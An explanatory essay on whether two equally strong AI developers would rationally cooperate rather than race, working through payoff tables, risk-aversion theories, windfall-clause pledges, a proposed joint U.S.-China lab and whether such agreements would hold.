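# Whether two equally strong AI developers would rationally cooperate instead of racing, and what the risk-aversion argument requires

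## The question, the players and the basic game theory

An AI race is a contest in which two or more developers each try to be first to build a system with some new level of ability, and accept extra cost or danger to get there sooner. The developers can be companies or states. In much of the literature, the goal is artificial superintelligence, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines as an AI system far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. The question here is whether two equally strong developers, each acting in its own interest, would rather compete for everything or agree to hold back and each take a share. This is narrower than the question of whether such a race would be good for the world.

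Suppose companies A and B have equally good researchers and equal funding and computing power. Each expects to have a system that can do its own AI research within about two years. Whichever company gets there first will improve its system faster than the other can follow, and will gain most of the market and considerable influence over governments, leaving the other with little. Neither has reason to think it is ahead. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, a condition called parity. The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, and its size depends on what the two sides care about. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, pointed out that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race.

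The arithmetic is the same if the developers are two governments instead of two companies, but the prize is military. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. In both versions, the analysis treats each developer as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. That assumption is questionable for a company whose board, investors and staff disagree, and more so for a state.

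### Four courses of action

A and B can race at full speed, race more slowly, stop, or build the system jointly.

Racing more slowly means spending time on testing and safeguards that a developer in a hurry would skip. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how far to skimp on precautions in order to finish first. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster. If companies A and B both slow down by the same amount, the work gets safer and each still has a one in two chance of winning the race.

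Developers can remove the question of who wins either by stopping or by building jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a recent plan for stopping from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. A temporary halt only postpones the contest, unless the parties also agree on what happens afterwards. Partners in a joint project will compete inside it if they have not agreed on their shares and their say over the finished system.

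"Mutual restraint" covers all three milder courses, provided both developers follow them under an agreement. But the argument from risk aversion doesn't apply equally to all three. It is an argument for trading a gamble for a certainty, and developers that agree to go slower still face the gamble. A risk-averse developer may welcome the lower cost and danger, but it is no more certain about its own fate than before.

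### Gambles and the dislike of risk

A coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected value is the sum of each payment multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to the toss is risk-averse, someone indifferent between them is risk-neutral, and someone who prefers the toss is risk-seeking.

Economists describe these attitudes with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, so let nothing have utility 0 and $100 have utility 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 for everybody, but people differ in the utility they assign to the sums in between. Suppose a person's utility for x dollars is √(x/100). A sure $50 is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71, which is more than the toss's 0.5. The first $50 adds 0.71 and the second adds only 0.29. Economists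 call this diminishing marginal utility, and it amounts to risk aversion about money. A sure $25 is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to this person, the same as the toss, so $25 is the toss's certainty equivalent. For a risk-neutral person, the certainty equivalent is $50.

The same reasoning applies to the race. If losing has utility 0 and winning has utility 1, racing at parity has an expected utility of ½ for A, whatever A's attitude to risk. That attitude affects only s, the utility of the outcome A would get under the agreement. Because s is a utility, it can differ from the fraction of the prize that A receives. Half the prize has a utility of 0.71 for the square-root chooser, 0.5 for a risk-neutral one, and 0.25 for a risk-seeker whose utility is the square of the fraction. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have argued that equals who dislike risk should prefer a sure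 share to an even chance of everything. In these terms, they claim that s exceeds ½.

### One table, three games

Each developer has two choices, so there are four outcomes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | s, s | 1 − q, q |
| A races | q, 1 − q | ½, ½ |

The defector's chance, q, is the probability that a developer wins if it races while the other holds back. Two equally strong developers have even odds when both race. Their equality doesn't determine q, but q should normally be above one half because the rival has slowed or stopped. The payoffs leave out the cost of racing and the risk of shared catastrophe, a disaster from the technology that would harm winner and loser alike. Including that risk would make every outcome that involves racing worse for everyone.

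A's best reply to a given choice by B is the choice that earns A the most against it. A choice is dominant if it is A's best reply to everything B might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either side.

Now fix q at 0.8 and change nothing but s.

| s | A's ranking, best to worst | Game | Equilibria |
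|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | race alone (0.8), both race (0.5), both hold back (0.4), hold back alone (0.2) | Deadlock | both race |
| 0.7 | race alone (0.8), both hold back (0.7), both race (0.5), hold back alone (0.2) | Prisoner's dilemma | both race |
| 0.9 | both hold back (0.9), race alone (0.8), both race (0.5), hold back alone (0.2) | Stag hunt | both hold back; both race |

A value of 0.4 would fit a risk-neutral developer that expects a joint project to waste a fifth of the prize, leaving each side with half of the remainder, or 40% of the whole. Two such developers are in deadlock, meaning that both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. They have nothing to negotiate, and neither sees the race as a failure.

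If mutual restraint is worth 0.7, roughly its value to the square-root chooser, both developers are better off if both hold back than if both race. But if B holds back, A gets 0.8 by racing and 0.7 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0.2 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.5 instead of 0.7, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

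A developer at 0.9 thinks half the prize would buy it almost everything it wants. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too. If B races, A does best to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. Everything turns on what each expects of the other, and with these numbers A should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. At even odds on B's behaviour, racing earns A 0.65 on average and holding back 0.55, so racing is what game theorists call the risk-dominant choice. (The name is unlucky. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about the other player, and a person can work it out without knowing anything about attitudes to gambling over the prize, once the utilities are on the table.)

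Katzke and Futerman believe that a race to superintelligence has the payoff ordering of a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, 2 from defecting alone and 0 from cooperating alone. (Their printed table fits their definition only if the column player's number comes first. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperation better whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma.) With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. They add that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred restraint. The ordering would stay the same, but the trust required would rise steeply. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.5 instead of 10, a state would have to be 67% sure. They base the ordering on the dangers of racing,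 which for them are war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power that liberal democracy might not survive, so their case has little to do with risk aversion.

### Where the question came from

The early literature approached the AI race through arms control. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of AI. Some writers wanted such regulation, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and some of these opponents cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman set out how software as capable as a skilled human differs from nuclear weapons.

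In a later extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong described an AI arms race between states that might be "winner-take-all". The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and those behind could catch up. But if AI greatly accelerated research, a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader could perhaps disarm it safely. They also gave several reasons for states to agree on controls: an accident could harm everybody, any state might find itself under another's military dominance, and an agreement could allow more careful development that benefited all the powers.

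Risk aversion is not on that list, but fear of a rival's dominance can have much the same effect. If losing means ruin and a shared outcome averts it, then the shared outcome is much closer in value to winning than to losing, and s is high. Shulman and Armstrong, however, expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitude to risk, to be the most likely to take the lead. If they are right, the developers leading a race are unlikely to be cautious.

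Nick Bostrom came closer to the risk-aversion argument in a section on collaboration in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of that section, Bostrom warned of a race in which all sides sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety and more equal outcomes. Equal outcomes might be easier to compromise over than one would expect, because people benefit less from each additional unit of resources. A person whose wants can largely be satisfied by a modest share is also risk-averse about resources, although the summary presents the point as one about compromise, not gambles. Bostrom also cautioned that future resources might buy extra years of life, whereas today they buy entertainments that nobody has time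 for, and a larger share would then still be worth having.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in starting early, when nobody knows who stands to gain most, and a difficulty, because few people think the project is important at that stage. Parity has a somewhat similar effect, because when two developers have equal odds, neither is a favourite who would lose by an equal split. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear with the summary, doubted that such a simple model of a race fits reality well and thought it was useful mainly for probing assumptions. A two-by-two table should also be used mainly for that purpose.

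Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) made the argument explicit shortly afterwards in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They start from the fact that nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where. They argue that most actors have rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth and are therefore risk-averse about it, so most would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the winnings. They extend the point to power. They think most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so preferring the certainty reflects only risk aversion.

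The example is persuasive about individuals, but less so about a government or a company whose founders have already risked everything once. In the example, an individual most wants control of their own life, and a rival's laboratory is not obviously equivalent to that. Bostrom and colleagues themselves note that some actors will choose to take large gambles, and that an upstart whose gamble succeeds could displace even the best-hedged incumbent.

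### Preferring restraint and keeping to it

Whether A and B both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing is a separate question from whether A would keep holding back once it expected B to do so. The first depends on whether s, the value of a sure share, exceeds ½, the value of an even chance. Risk aversion bears directly on this comparison because it raises s. The second depends on whether s exceeds q, a defector's chance of winning, which is no longer even. The square-root chooser with half the prize in hand would sign an agreement, since 0.71 is more than 0.5, but would break it as soon as q rose above 0.71.

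## When a sure share beats an even chance of winning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had caught up, both countries should race less, whereas many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

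Their analogy is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead may be right to run. Two runners who start level should run only if they can't call the race off. If they can, Goldstein and Salib think they obviously should, since then nobody gets the money and nobody dies. They go on to put the point in terms of expected value and risk. At parity, each country has a serious chance of losing, so racing is worth less on average, and riches and ruin both become likely. Countries that are averse to the risk of permanent domination should therefore be less willing to race the closer the contest looks. (They also argue, on separate grounds, that spending on a lead buys least when rivals are level.)

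For the real race, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, recommend that the United States and China found a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits through tax revenue. They prefer this to disarmament because of what each country expects to gain from AI. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and growth it expects from the technology, and they think that is too much to give up.

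A finished model, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader that shared its best model would let its rival catch up at once. But either country could share a second-rate model and keep a better one secret. The joint laboratory, nicknamed OpenSeek, is meant to solve this problem by being the best in the world. It would merge leading American and Chinese companies, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's models and roughly half the computing power for running them, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

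### The arithmetic of a split

If losing has a utility of 0 and winning has a utility of 1, a developer prefers an agreement to an even race when s, the utility of its share under the agreement, is above ½. If the prize is 100 units of wealth and the loser gets nothing, a developer with square-root utility values the race the same as a sure 25. An equal split gives it 50, so s is about 0.71. It should accept any sure share above 25, so two such developers splitting equally could lose almost half the prize to inspections and bureaucracy and still do better than by racing.

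A risk-neutral developer, by contrast, is indifferent between an even race and an equal split that wastes nothing, and it will turn down an equal split that wastes anything. If racing also uses up resources, the saving counts in favour of the split. When only one of the two developers is risk-averse, they can still make a deal, though probably not an equal one. The risk-averse developer needs more than 25 out of 100 and the risk-neutral one needs more than 50, which leaves 25 to bargain over. The risk-averse developer may well get the smaller share because of its caution.

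Goldstein and Salib's claim that parity makes racing less attractive is true for the country that used to be ahead, but racing becomes more attractive to its rival. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the leader's chance of winning falls from 90% to 50%, while the rival's rises from 10% to 50%. With square-root utility, the smallest sure amount the leader would accept instead of racing falls from 81 to 25, and the rival's minimum rises from 1 to 25. The case for a deal at parity rests on the sum of the two minimums, which falls from 82 to 50 and so leaves more to divide. Parity also makes an equal split acceptable to both sides, although near-parity is enough. With this utility, both accept 50 as long as neither has more than a 71% chance of winning.

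*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, works through a case with much stronger risk aversion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and have 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. At even odds, each side values the race as much as a sure 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. On the scale used here, s is about 0.92.

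| A's chance of winning | A's minimum, square root | B's minimum, square root | Left over, square root | Left over, Forethought's logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 98 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 | 94 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 | 60 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 | 9 |

All amounts are percentages of the prize. The last two columns show what remains after each side receives just enough to make it indifferent between racing and cooperating.

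Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the surplus the two sides can share. Two rivals who start at even odds and expect news that will make one of them a 70% favourite have 50 to share today but will have only 42 afterwards, whichever side the news favours. Waiting for news reduces the surplus on average from any starting odds, because a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them takes off. The side that is ahead may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle now.

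This assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each of two square-root developers thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each wants more than 56 units, and 100 units can't satisfy both. So equal rivals also have to believe that they are equal, or at least not overestimate their own chances by too much. Strong risk aversion makes this less of a problem. In Forethought's example, each side could think it has a 90% chance of winning and still accept half.

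### Sharing the prize, cancelling the race, slowing down

The footrace example is an argument for cancelling the race, while the joint laboratory is a way to share the prize. A risk-averse developer can want one of these arrangements and refuse the other.

With Forethought's numbers, if the two countries cancelled their race for good, each would keep the 10 units it has today. Those 10 units have a utility of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the race is worth 0.5. So although each country would accept 5,000 units, or even a little over 100, instead of racing, it would rather race than stay at 10. With logarithmic utility, cancelling beats an even race only if losing would divide a country's resources by more than winning would multiply them, but here winning multiplies them by a thousand and losing divides them by ten. Goldstein and Salib's runners are in the opposite position, because the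 bullet would harm them much more than the money would help them.

The risk-aversion argument is therefore much stronger for joint development than for a permanent halt. It favours a halt only if losing would be a catastrophe compared with the present. Goldstein and Salib think it would be, because the loser might face destruction in a one-sided war, but they also reject disarmament because of the benefits it would forgo. These beliefs are compatible, and together they imply that a joint laboratory is better than a halt. They leave open whether a halt is better than a race.

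If two developers agree to race more slowly but their odds of winning stay the same, each still faces the same gamble, so risk aversion over the prize gives them no reason to make the agreement.

Even a joint laboratory would only partly remove the gamble. Equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal power, so Goldstein and Salib want the computing power split as well as the models. The value of sharing also depends on the prize. Two countries can both have a cure for a disease without either having less of it. When the prize is a good like this, half-ownership of the laboratory gives each side nearly everything that winning would have, so s is close to 1 even for a risk-neutral country. When the prize is dominance, sharing the best model means that neither country dominates and each gets safety from domination by the other. How much that safety is worth to a country depends on how it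 ranks ruling, being ruled, and living beside an equal.

Finally, utility has to curve over the range of the race's possible outcomes. In Forethought's example, much of the effect comes from how little the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, an even race would be worth a sure 3,162 units instead of 100, and the value of a sure 5,000 would fall from 0.92 to 0.70. A large company that would remain rich and independent after coming second is in a similar position. The curve can also bend the other way. A founder who wants to decide how the technology develops may find that half the votes on a board give them very little control over it, and would then put s below ½. Which curve fits actual companies and governments is an empirical question.

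### What "risk aversion" means without a measured prize

The footrace is persuasive, but it isn't clear that risk aversion is the reason. A runner who is neutral about gambles over money could still cancel the race because she considers death much worse than the money is good. Suppose she counts $50 million as a gain of 1, her own death as a loss of 10, and the cancelled race as 0. The even race is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5 to her, so she cancels. On the 0-to-1 scale, her s is 10/11, or about 0.91.

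O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticised political scientists for overlooking this difference. The economists' definition of risk aversion makes sense only if a gamble has an average that doesn't depend on the chooser's preferences. This requires the prize to be something like money, where the step from $2 to $3 is the same size as the step from $5 to $6. Decisions about war or alliances usually involve several aims that have no such unit. O'Neill concluded that many statements about national leaders' risk aversion had no definite meaning.

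One example O'Neill discussed is close to a two-country AI race. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had placed three outcomes at equal distances along a line, with losing a war at one end, the status quo in the middle, and winning at the other end. He classified a leader as risk-averse if the leader's utility for the status quo was above the midpoint between the utilities of losing and winning. O'Neill objected that nothing makes those distances equal. If an analyst divided "losing" into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively, the middle outcome would change, and a leader classified as risk-averse might be reclassified as risk-seeking even though the leader's preferences were the same.

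The same is true of domination, balance and defeat in the AI race. If the prize has no unit, calling a country risk-averse only means that its s is above ½, which is the conclusion its risk aversion was supposed to support. Goldstein and Salib's argument still works, but it rests on a claim about values, namely that a country loses more by going from balance to defeat than it gains by going from balance to domination. Someone who disagrees with them should dispute that claim, and general evidence about whether leaders are cautious won't settle it.

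O'Neill also describes an exam question in which a risk-averse person chooses between a sure outcome with utility 100 and an even gamble with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent, because the utilities already include their attitude to risk, but students want to say that the person takes the sure outcome. In the AI race, the same mistake would be to assign a joint project a utility of 0.5 and then add that a cautious developer would prefer it to racing.

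The difficulty is smaller for companies because profit has a unit, but the choice of unit still matters. O'Neill describes an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years at an uncertain interest rate. O'Neill chooses a utility function that makes the investor risk-seeking about the rate and shows that the same function makes the investor risk-averse about the final sum. This happens because, with compounding, each extra percentage point of interest adds more to the final sum than the one before. The investor's decision is the same under either description. Similarly, a company could be risk-averse about profit and risk-seeking about market share, if each extra point of share adds sufficiently more profit than the one before.

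O'Neill offers two replacements that need no unit. The first is comparative. If A puts an equal share at 0.9 of the way from losing to winning and B puts it at 0.6, A is more risk-averse than B. This can rank two governments, but it doesn't establish that either is risk-averse in itself. The second applies when a prize has separate parts. Suppose somebody would like both a sports car and a speedboat. One gamble gives an even chance of both or neither, and the other gives an even chance of the car alone or the boat alone. The chance of getting the car is the same in both gambles, and so is the chance of getting the boat. A person who prefers the second gamble, which guarantees one of them, is risk-averse in O'Neill's sense.

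This second definition could apply to AI developers. Suppose the prize is the commercial market and the government's defence contracts, and the winner of a race takes both. The rivals could instead agree to take one each and draw lots to decide who gets which. A developer that prefers drawing lots to racing dislikes all-or-nothing outcomes, and we can learn this without measuring influence or security.

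### Disliking the gamble itself

So far, risk aversion has meant that the second half of the prize adds less value than the first. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that there is another kind. Suppose Alice and Bob can each take $50 or toss a coin for $100 or nothing, and both take the $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Under standard theory, both must have a curved utility function, which seems wrong for Bob because he objects to the spread between the gamble's outcomes.

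In Buchak's theory, the chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability p:

value = u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of one half gets a weight of only one quarter, and a coin toss for $100 is worth $25 to someone who values money linearly. An even race for a prize of utility 1 is then worth 0.25, so s only has to exceed 0.25 for an agreement to be better than racing. A developer like Bob, for whom half the prize has a utility of ½, would prefer the split by a wide margin.

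Bob's figure of 25 matches the square-root developer's. The two agree about every gamble between the whole prize and nothing, since both value a chance p of winning 100 at 100 × p². They differ when the loser keeps something. Suppose the winner ends with 100 and the loser with 50, so the average is 75. The square-root developer values this race at about 73 and would give up very little for a settlement. Bob values it at 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.5. So if coming second would be comfortable, diminishing utility gives hardly any reason to cooperate, but a dislike of gambles as such still gives some.

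Buchak's theory also at least partly avoids O'Neill's objection. Someone like Bob can be risk-averse about utility itself, without reference to a unit of money or territory, and the students' answer to the examination question would be correct for him.

The best-known evidence that people choose as Bob does comes from the economist Maurice Allais. His example can be put in terms of a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. The other 11 either all pay $1 million, or 10 of them pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million. In the second choice, the 89 tickets pay $1 million under either option and the other 11 are as before. Now most people take the certain million. No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the two problems differ only in the 89 tickets, which pay the same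 whichever option one takes. Under the sure-thing principle, such tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Buchak's theory allows people to violate this principle, and she thinks they can do so rationally, since people with the same desires and beliefs may reasonably differ over how much to prioritise a secure minimum over a high maximum.

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objected that such people, when making a series of choices, may adopt a plan that turns out worse than some available alternative whatever happens. Buchak replied to Briggs and another critic, Richard Pettigrew, that her original claims still stood, but conceded that the theory has drawbacks. Another difficulty is how much of a person's life to count as part of a decision. The original case for the theory rests on isolated lotteries, and Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, found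 that when they set Allais's choices within a person's wider prospects, the model came out risk-seeking on one natural description. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argued that for an agent who judges long courses of action as wholes, the theory's recommendations are nearly the same as those of expected utility.

Thoma's objection is weaker when applied to a race for everything than to ordinary investments. A company makes many investments, and the good and bad results partly offset each other, but no later gamble would offset the loss of a decisive race. Briggs's objection applies in full, because an AI race involves a long series of decisions about when to invest, when to talk and when to stop. The claim that equally strong developers who dislike risk would rationally cooperate is easier to defend if it relies on diminishing utility, which both sides of this dispute accept.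 Someone who only wants to predict what developers will do can use Buchak's theory without settling whether Bob is rational.

She also warns against estimating the curve from people's choices about small gambles. She cites the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that if people maximise expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anybody would refuse the second gamble no matter how large the gain. Diminishing utility alone therefore can't explain caution about small gambles, and that caution is a poor guide to how utility curves over the stakes of an AI race.

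### Sharing the winnings without slowing down

People who dislike risk usually buy insurance rather than give up the risky activity. Forethought gives an example in which two parties each have an even chance of getting 100 or 25, and whenever one gets 100, the other gets 25. Each party's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. If they agree to split the total equally, without changing anything else, each is sure of 62.5, and expected utility rises from 7.5 to 7.91.

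Developers A and B could do the same by promising that the winner would give the loser half the prize, then racing at full speed. Each would be sure of 50 units, the same as from an equal split under mutual restraint, and s would again be 0.71. The two arrangements are equally good in terms of risk aversion over the prize. But if they race, both developers can keep skimping on tests, and all the dangers of haste remain. An argument that equally strong developers would slow down or stop therefore needs another reason for them to prefer restraint to insurance.

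Insurance weakens the motive for racing. If the winner must hand over half, it ends up no richer than the loser, and neither has a financial reason to hurry. A smaller pledge also weakens the motive. If the winner hands over 30 units, each square-root developer values the race as much as a sure 48 units, close to the 50 it would get from full insurance, and the difference in utility between winning and losing drops from 1 to 0.29. Rivals may still race for things the contract doesn't cover, such as fame or control of the technology. They may also become lazy, since each gets its share whoever does the work.

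Windfall clauses are the best-known proposal of this type. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity broadly. It defines these as profits that a company could earn only through an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A company that lost the race would receive none of the money directly, so the clause insures it only to the extent that it cares about the causes the money supports.

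Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied how such a pledge would affect a race. They started from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each firm chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, and the winner's level is the probability that there is no disaster. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

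Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader takes precautions of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose both firms pledge half of any windfall to causes that each firm values at 60% as much as its own profits. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 0.8 instead of 1 to the winner, and 0.55 instead of 0.5 to the loser. Losing is now less bad relative to winning, which has the same effect as lowering enmity to about 0.31. The leader raises its precautions to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls to 36%. After accounting for that chance, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.35, so both firms gain from the pledge.

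Bova and colleagues call this a benefit of sharing risk, but their firms maximise expected payoff, so the example doesn't depend on a dislike of gambles. The firms gain because the pledge makes a shared disaster less likely. When rivals are exactly equal, the lead is zero and the leader takes no precautions. A partial pledge doesn't change this, because it only reduces the number the lead is divided by, and the result is still zero. Only a pledge of the entire windfall would make such firms careful. That may be more realistic than it sounds if the windfall is remote when the firms sign. In a two-firm example where neither yet knows its own strength, Bova and colleagues found that a full pledge was worth signing as long as the firms considered the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster.

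They suggest that the pledge should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But the temptation to break the pledge is greatest after the race, when the winner has the money. If a winner with square-root utility owes half the prize, its utility is 0.71 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. The pledge was attractive because the firm feared losing, and after winning it no longer faces that risk.

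An unreliable pledge can still be worth signing. If A and B are equally likely to cheat, signing leaves each better off on average than racing without a pledge, because even a promise that the winner keeps one time in ten provides a little insurance. But an honest developer can lose by signing with a less honest one. If A would certainly keep the pledge, it should sign only if it thinks B would keep it with a probability above about 41%. Below that, what A could expect to receive if it lost wouldn't make up for what it would give away if it won.

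Courts could raise this probability for ordinary companies, though perhaps not by much. Forethought notes that an escrow account can't hold wealth that doesn't yet exist, and that most common-law systems generally don't let people assign income from contracts that haven't yet been made. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* relays another worry, that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the parties are states, no court has power over both, and the threat of sanctions or a bad reputation would do little to deter a country that has just gained a decisive advantage. Forethought discusses remedies such as jointly building an AI-controlled force to uphold the deal. It is unsure whether any of them would work, but is more hopeful than not.

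The joint laboratory has an advantage here over a pledge, because each country would receive its copy of every model and its half of the computing power while the work was going on. Neither would have to wait for a victorious rival to keep its promise. The main weakness would come earlier, when either partner might secretly start a better laboratory.

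## Whether either side would keep the agreement

Suppose A and B set up a joint laboratory, and B is tempted to start a better one in secret. Let s be the value of B's share, and q the defector's chance of winning. If A keeps its promise, B gains by cheating only if q is greater than s. The two developers are therefore in a stag hunt if s is greater than q, and in a prisoner's dilemma if s is between ½ and q.

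If s is below ½, the two are in deadlock and never sign. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game whose single rounds are like this, since each player earns 2 if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. (Over a whole race, mutual safety pays better once the accumulated risk can exceed about 13%.)

Risk aversion raises s, the value of half the prize relative to the whole, without changing q, a defector's chance of winning. It can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, unless a defector is certain to win. Then q is 1, and a stag hunt would require half the prize to be worth more than all of it.

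### How large an advantage an agreement can survive

For a developer with square-root utility, half the prize is worth 0.71. Whether it keeps the agreement then depends on q.

| Defector's chance, q | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | Better choice at even odds on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | hold back | 48% | hold back |
| 0.7 | hold back | 97% | race |
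| 0.8 | race | no amount is enough | race |

The third column comes from weighing two mistakes: racing when B complies, which loses A s − q, and complying when B races, which loses A q − ½. A should therefore comply only if its confidence that B will comply is above (q − ½)/(s − ½). Restraint is risk-dominant if A should comply even when that confidence is one half, which requires s to be above 2q − ½. At q = 0.6, s must be above 0.70, so 0.71 is just enough. At q = 0.7, s must be above 0.90.

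So at q = 0.7, neither side gains by being the first to leave the agreement, but if it thinks there is even a 4% chance that the other will leave, racing is the better choice. Stronger risk aversion helps up to a point. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, where s is 0.92, neither side would cheat a compliant partner unless q exceeded 0.92, but racing becomes the risk-dominant choice once q passes 0.71. Since s can't exceed 1, restraint is never risk-dominant when q is above 0.75, however much the two sides dislike risk.

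Waste affects whether developers keep the agreement more than whether they sign it. If two developers with square-root utility lose a fifth of the prize to bureaucracy, they still prefer an equal split to racing, but s falls to 0.63 and the agreement breaks down at q = 0.65.

For the agreement to hold, both sides must also be risk-averse, or the less risk-averse side must get a larger share. Suppose q is 0.6 and B is risk-neutral. An equal split is worth 0.5 to B, less than the 0.6 it expects from breaking the agreement, so B will race. A should race too if it expects this, although it would have kept its promise to a partner as risk-averse as itself. B complies only if it gets more than 60 of the 100 units, and A only if it gets more than 36. That leaves 4 units to bargain over, so a split of roughly 62 to 38 in B's favor would hold.

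### When each side expects to win

Two developers with square-root utility will both sign if each puts its chance of winning an open race at 65%, because 65% is below s. At least one of them must be overestimating its chance, since the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

Developers whose overconfidence is too mild to prevent an agreement may still break it. Suppose q is really 0.6, so racing alone improves a developer's odds of winning from 1:1 to 1.5:1. A developer that believes it starts with a 65% chance will apply the same improvement to those better odds and conclude that racing alone gives it a 74% chance. That is above 0.71, so it cheats.

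There is some reason to expect states to make such errors. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites research on armed conflict suggesting that states tend to be too optimistic about winning or too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. Such pessimism lowers a state's confidence that the other side will comply. At q = 0.7, a very small error of either kind would be enough.

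The obvious remedy is for the two sides to show each other their capabilities. But they may then discover that they are equally strong, and people disagree about whether knowing this would make them less inclined to race.

### How much a small lead is worth

Goldstein and Salib have a second argument that level rivals should race less. They suggest that in AI, a bigger lead may bring a more than proportionally bigger reward, unlike in a footrace, where the prize is the same whatever the winning margin. A country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain roughly an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They call this momentum and associate it with a takeoff, in which AI speeds up growth and the proceeds pay for better AI. When the rivals are level, the next step ahead is worth least, and the other side can match it anyway.

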